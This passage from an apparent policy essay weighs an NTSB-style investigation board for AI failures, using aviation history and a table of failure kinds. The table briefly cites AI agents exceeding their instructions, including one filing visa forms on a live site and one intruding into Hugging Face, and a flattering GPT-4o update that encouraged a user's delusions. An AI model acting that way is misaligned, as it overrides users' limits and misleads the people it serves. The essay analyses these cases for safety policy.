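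Publishing investigation findings can also be riskier for AI than for aviation. An airline mechanic who reads about a badly fitted bolt can check other aircraft for the same fault, and the information is of little use to a criminal. A report that explains exactly how someone got a chatbot to give dangerous instructions could help someone else do the same. Wei and Heim therefore separate safety from security. People need to share information about safety hazards to learn from them, but sharing information about security weaknesses carries risks.

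Software companies usually fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. This approach works less well for a fault inside a model. Wei and Heim observe that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to correct than ordinary security flaws, so a developer may make a dangerous answer rarer without eliminating it.

A board could publish the cause of an incident without the details that would help someone repeat it. The public needs to know that a company ignored a warning from its own testers, but not the exact words that defeated the safeguards. Some readers would suspect the board of protecting the company. They would have more reason for suspicion if the company decided what to withhold, as happened with METR's studies, than if the board decided and explained why.

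### How much of aviation's safety is due to boards

Advocates of an AI board usually begin with how safe flying has become. Sipics told StateScoop that one reason for decades of improvement was "the dedication to investigating incidents", because the industry used the lessons in training, air traffic control, aircraft design and maintenance. This is plausible and widely believed in aviation, but it is much harder to say how large the effect was.

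Aviation changed in other ways over the same period. Jet engines replaced less reliable piston engines, simulators improved training, radar coverage spread and regulators tightened their rules. Aviation also learns from mistakes in ways that don't involve a board. NASA's confidential reporting system has received more than two million reports, and the FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for people in the industry.

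A single safety improvement often has several causes. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain concentrated on a landing gear problem, and ten people died. The NTSB asked the FAA to press airlines to train captains to listen and other crew members to speak up. NASA had been studying the same weakness and held a workshop on it in 1979, and United started a training programme in 1981. Airlines around the world now teach these skills, but nobody can say how much the NTSB, NASA and United each contributed to that change.

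A proper test would compare similar countries with and without boards. That is nearly impossible, because Annex 13 obliges states to investigate serious accidents and almost every country with a large airline industry does so. Homendy wrote to Congress that the NTSB's full impact "can be difficult to quantify", since the agency measures success by accidents that did not happen.

The figures the NTSB does publish cannot settle the matter. The 82% success rate leaves out recommendations that are still open and counts some changes that would have happened anyway. The NTSB also counted 356 "safety actions" in 2025, which are improvements that companies and agencies made without a formal recommendation. By the NTSB's definition, some of these may have begun independently of any investigation.

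Cases where a regulator ignored a board's advice provide better evidence. Before the 1974 DC-10 crash outside Paris, the FAA ignored a board that had found the danger and proposed a remedy that would probably have prevented the crash. But people are more likely to remember ignored advice when a disaster follows, so a few such cases can't show how often boards are right.

The NTSB's work outside aviation is a reason for modest expectations of an AI board. The NTSB also investigates road crashes, with the same members and much the same methods, and tens of thousands of people still die on American roads every year. The comparison is rough, because most drivers are amateurs and the board investigates very few of their crashes, but it suggests that a board adds most where strict licensing, good records and a strong regulator already exist. A railway version of NASA's reporting system supports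 the same view. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it did not work.

AI today resembles the railroads in that scheme more than the airlines. Wei and Heim doubt that developers, who compete fiercely and guard their data, would report to one another as airlines do. They also note that labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's programmes, barely exist in the AI industry. An AI board could still be worthwhile, since explaining failures has some value even if few people act on the explanation, but its supporters shouldn't expect it to make AI as safe as aviation.

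### Which failures suit a board

| Kind of failure | Example | Main difficulty for investigators | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its instructions | Visa forms filed on a live website | Logs may be gone before anyone notices | Good |
| An agent breaks into a computer system | The intrusion at Hugging Face | Published details could help attackers | Good |
| An update changes a model for everyone | The flattering version of GPT-4o | The model may be replaced before the report is ready | Good, as a single case |
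| Someone comes to harm after long use of a chatbot | A user whose delusions it encouraged | Private transcripts and many other possible causes | Partial |
| Software makes biased decisions | Unequal treatment of job applicants | No single event, and records spread among employers | Partial, as a statistical study |
| Someone misuses a downloaded model | A hacker running an open-weight model | Often no logs, and no way to recall the model | Poor |
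| People's habits change slowly | Growing emotional reliance on chatbots | No event and no agreed point at which use becomes harm | Poor |

Self-driving cars, which the NTSB already investigates, fit the accident board model better than anything in the table, because they leave evidence on public streets and a regulator can order a recall. Among general-purpose systems, the first three kinds in the table fit best, because a developer holds most of the evidence and can apply the remedy. The triggers in both bills would mainly cover the break-ins. They would probably miss an update like GPT-4o's, which may have affected far more people and would have been one of the easier cases to investigate.

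A board would have to work differently in the two cases that partly fit the accident model. For harm to a chatbot's users, it could collect similar cases, with the consent of the users or their families, and look for what the conversations had in common. It might find that safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer, even if it could never determine what caused one person's breakdown. For biased decisions, it could work with the agencies that enforce discrimination law. Those agencies know the field, but they have to prove a violation and have less reason to ask how the software became biased.

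If an attacker used a downloaded model, a board could still examine the victim's computers and warn others about the method of attack. But it could seldom trace the failure to a decision that somebody could change, unless the developer had ignored known risks before publishing the model.

An accident board is least suited to studying slow changes in people's habits. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. An accident investigator could do little with that figure, but researchers who followed the same people for several years, and compared them with people who rarely used a chatbot, would have a much better chance of finding out whether the attachment harmed them.
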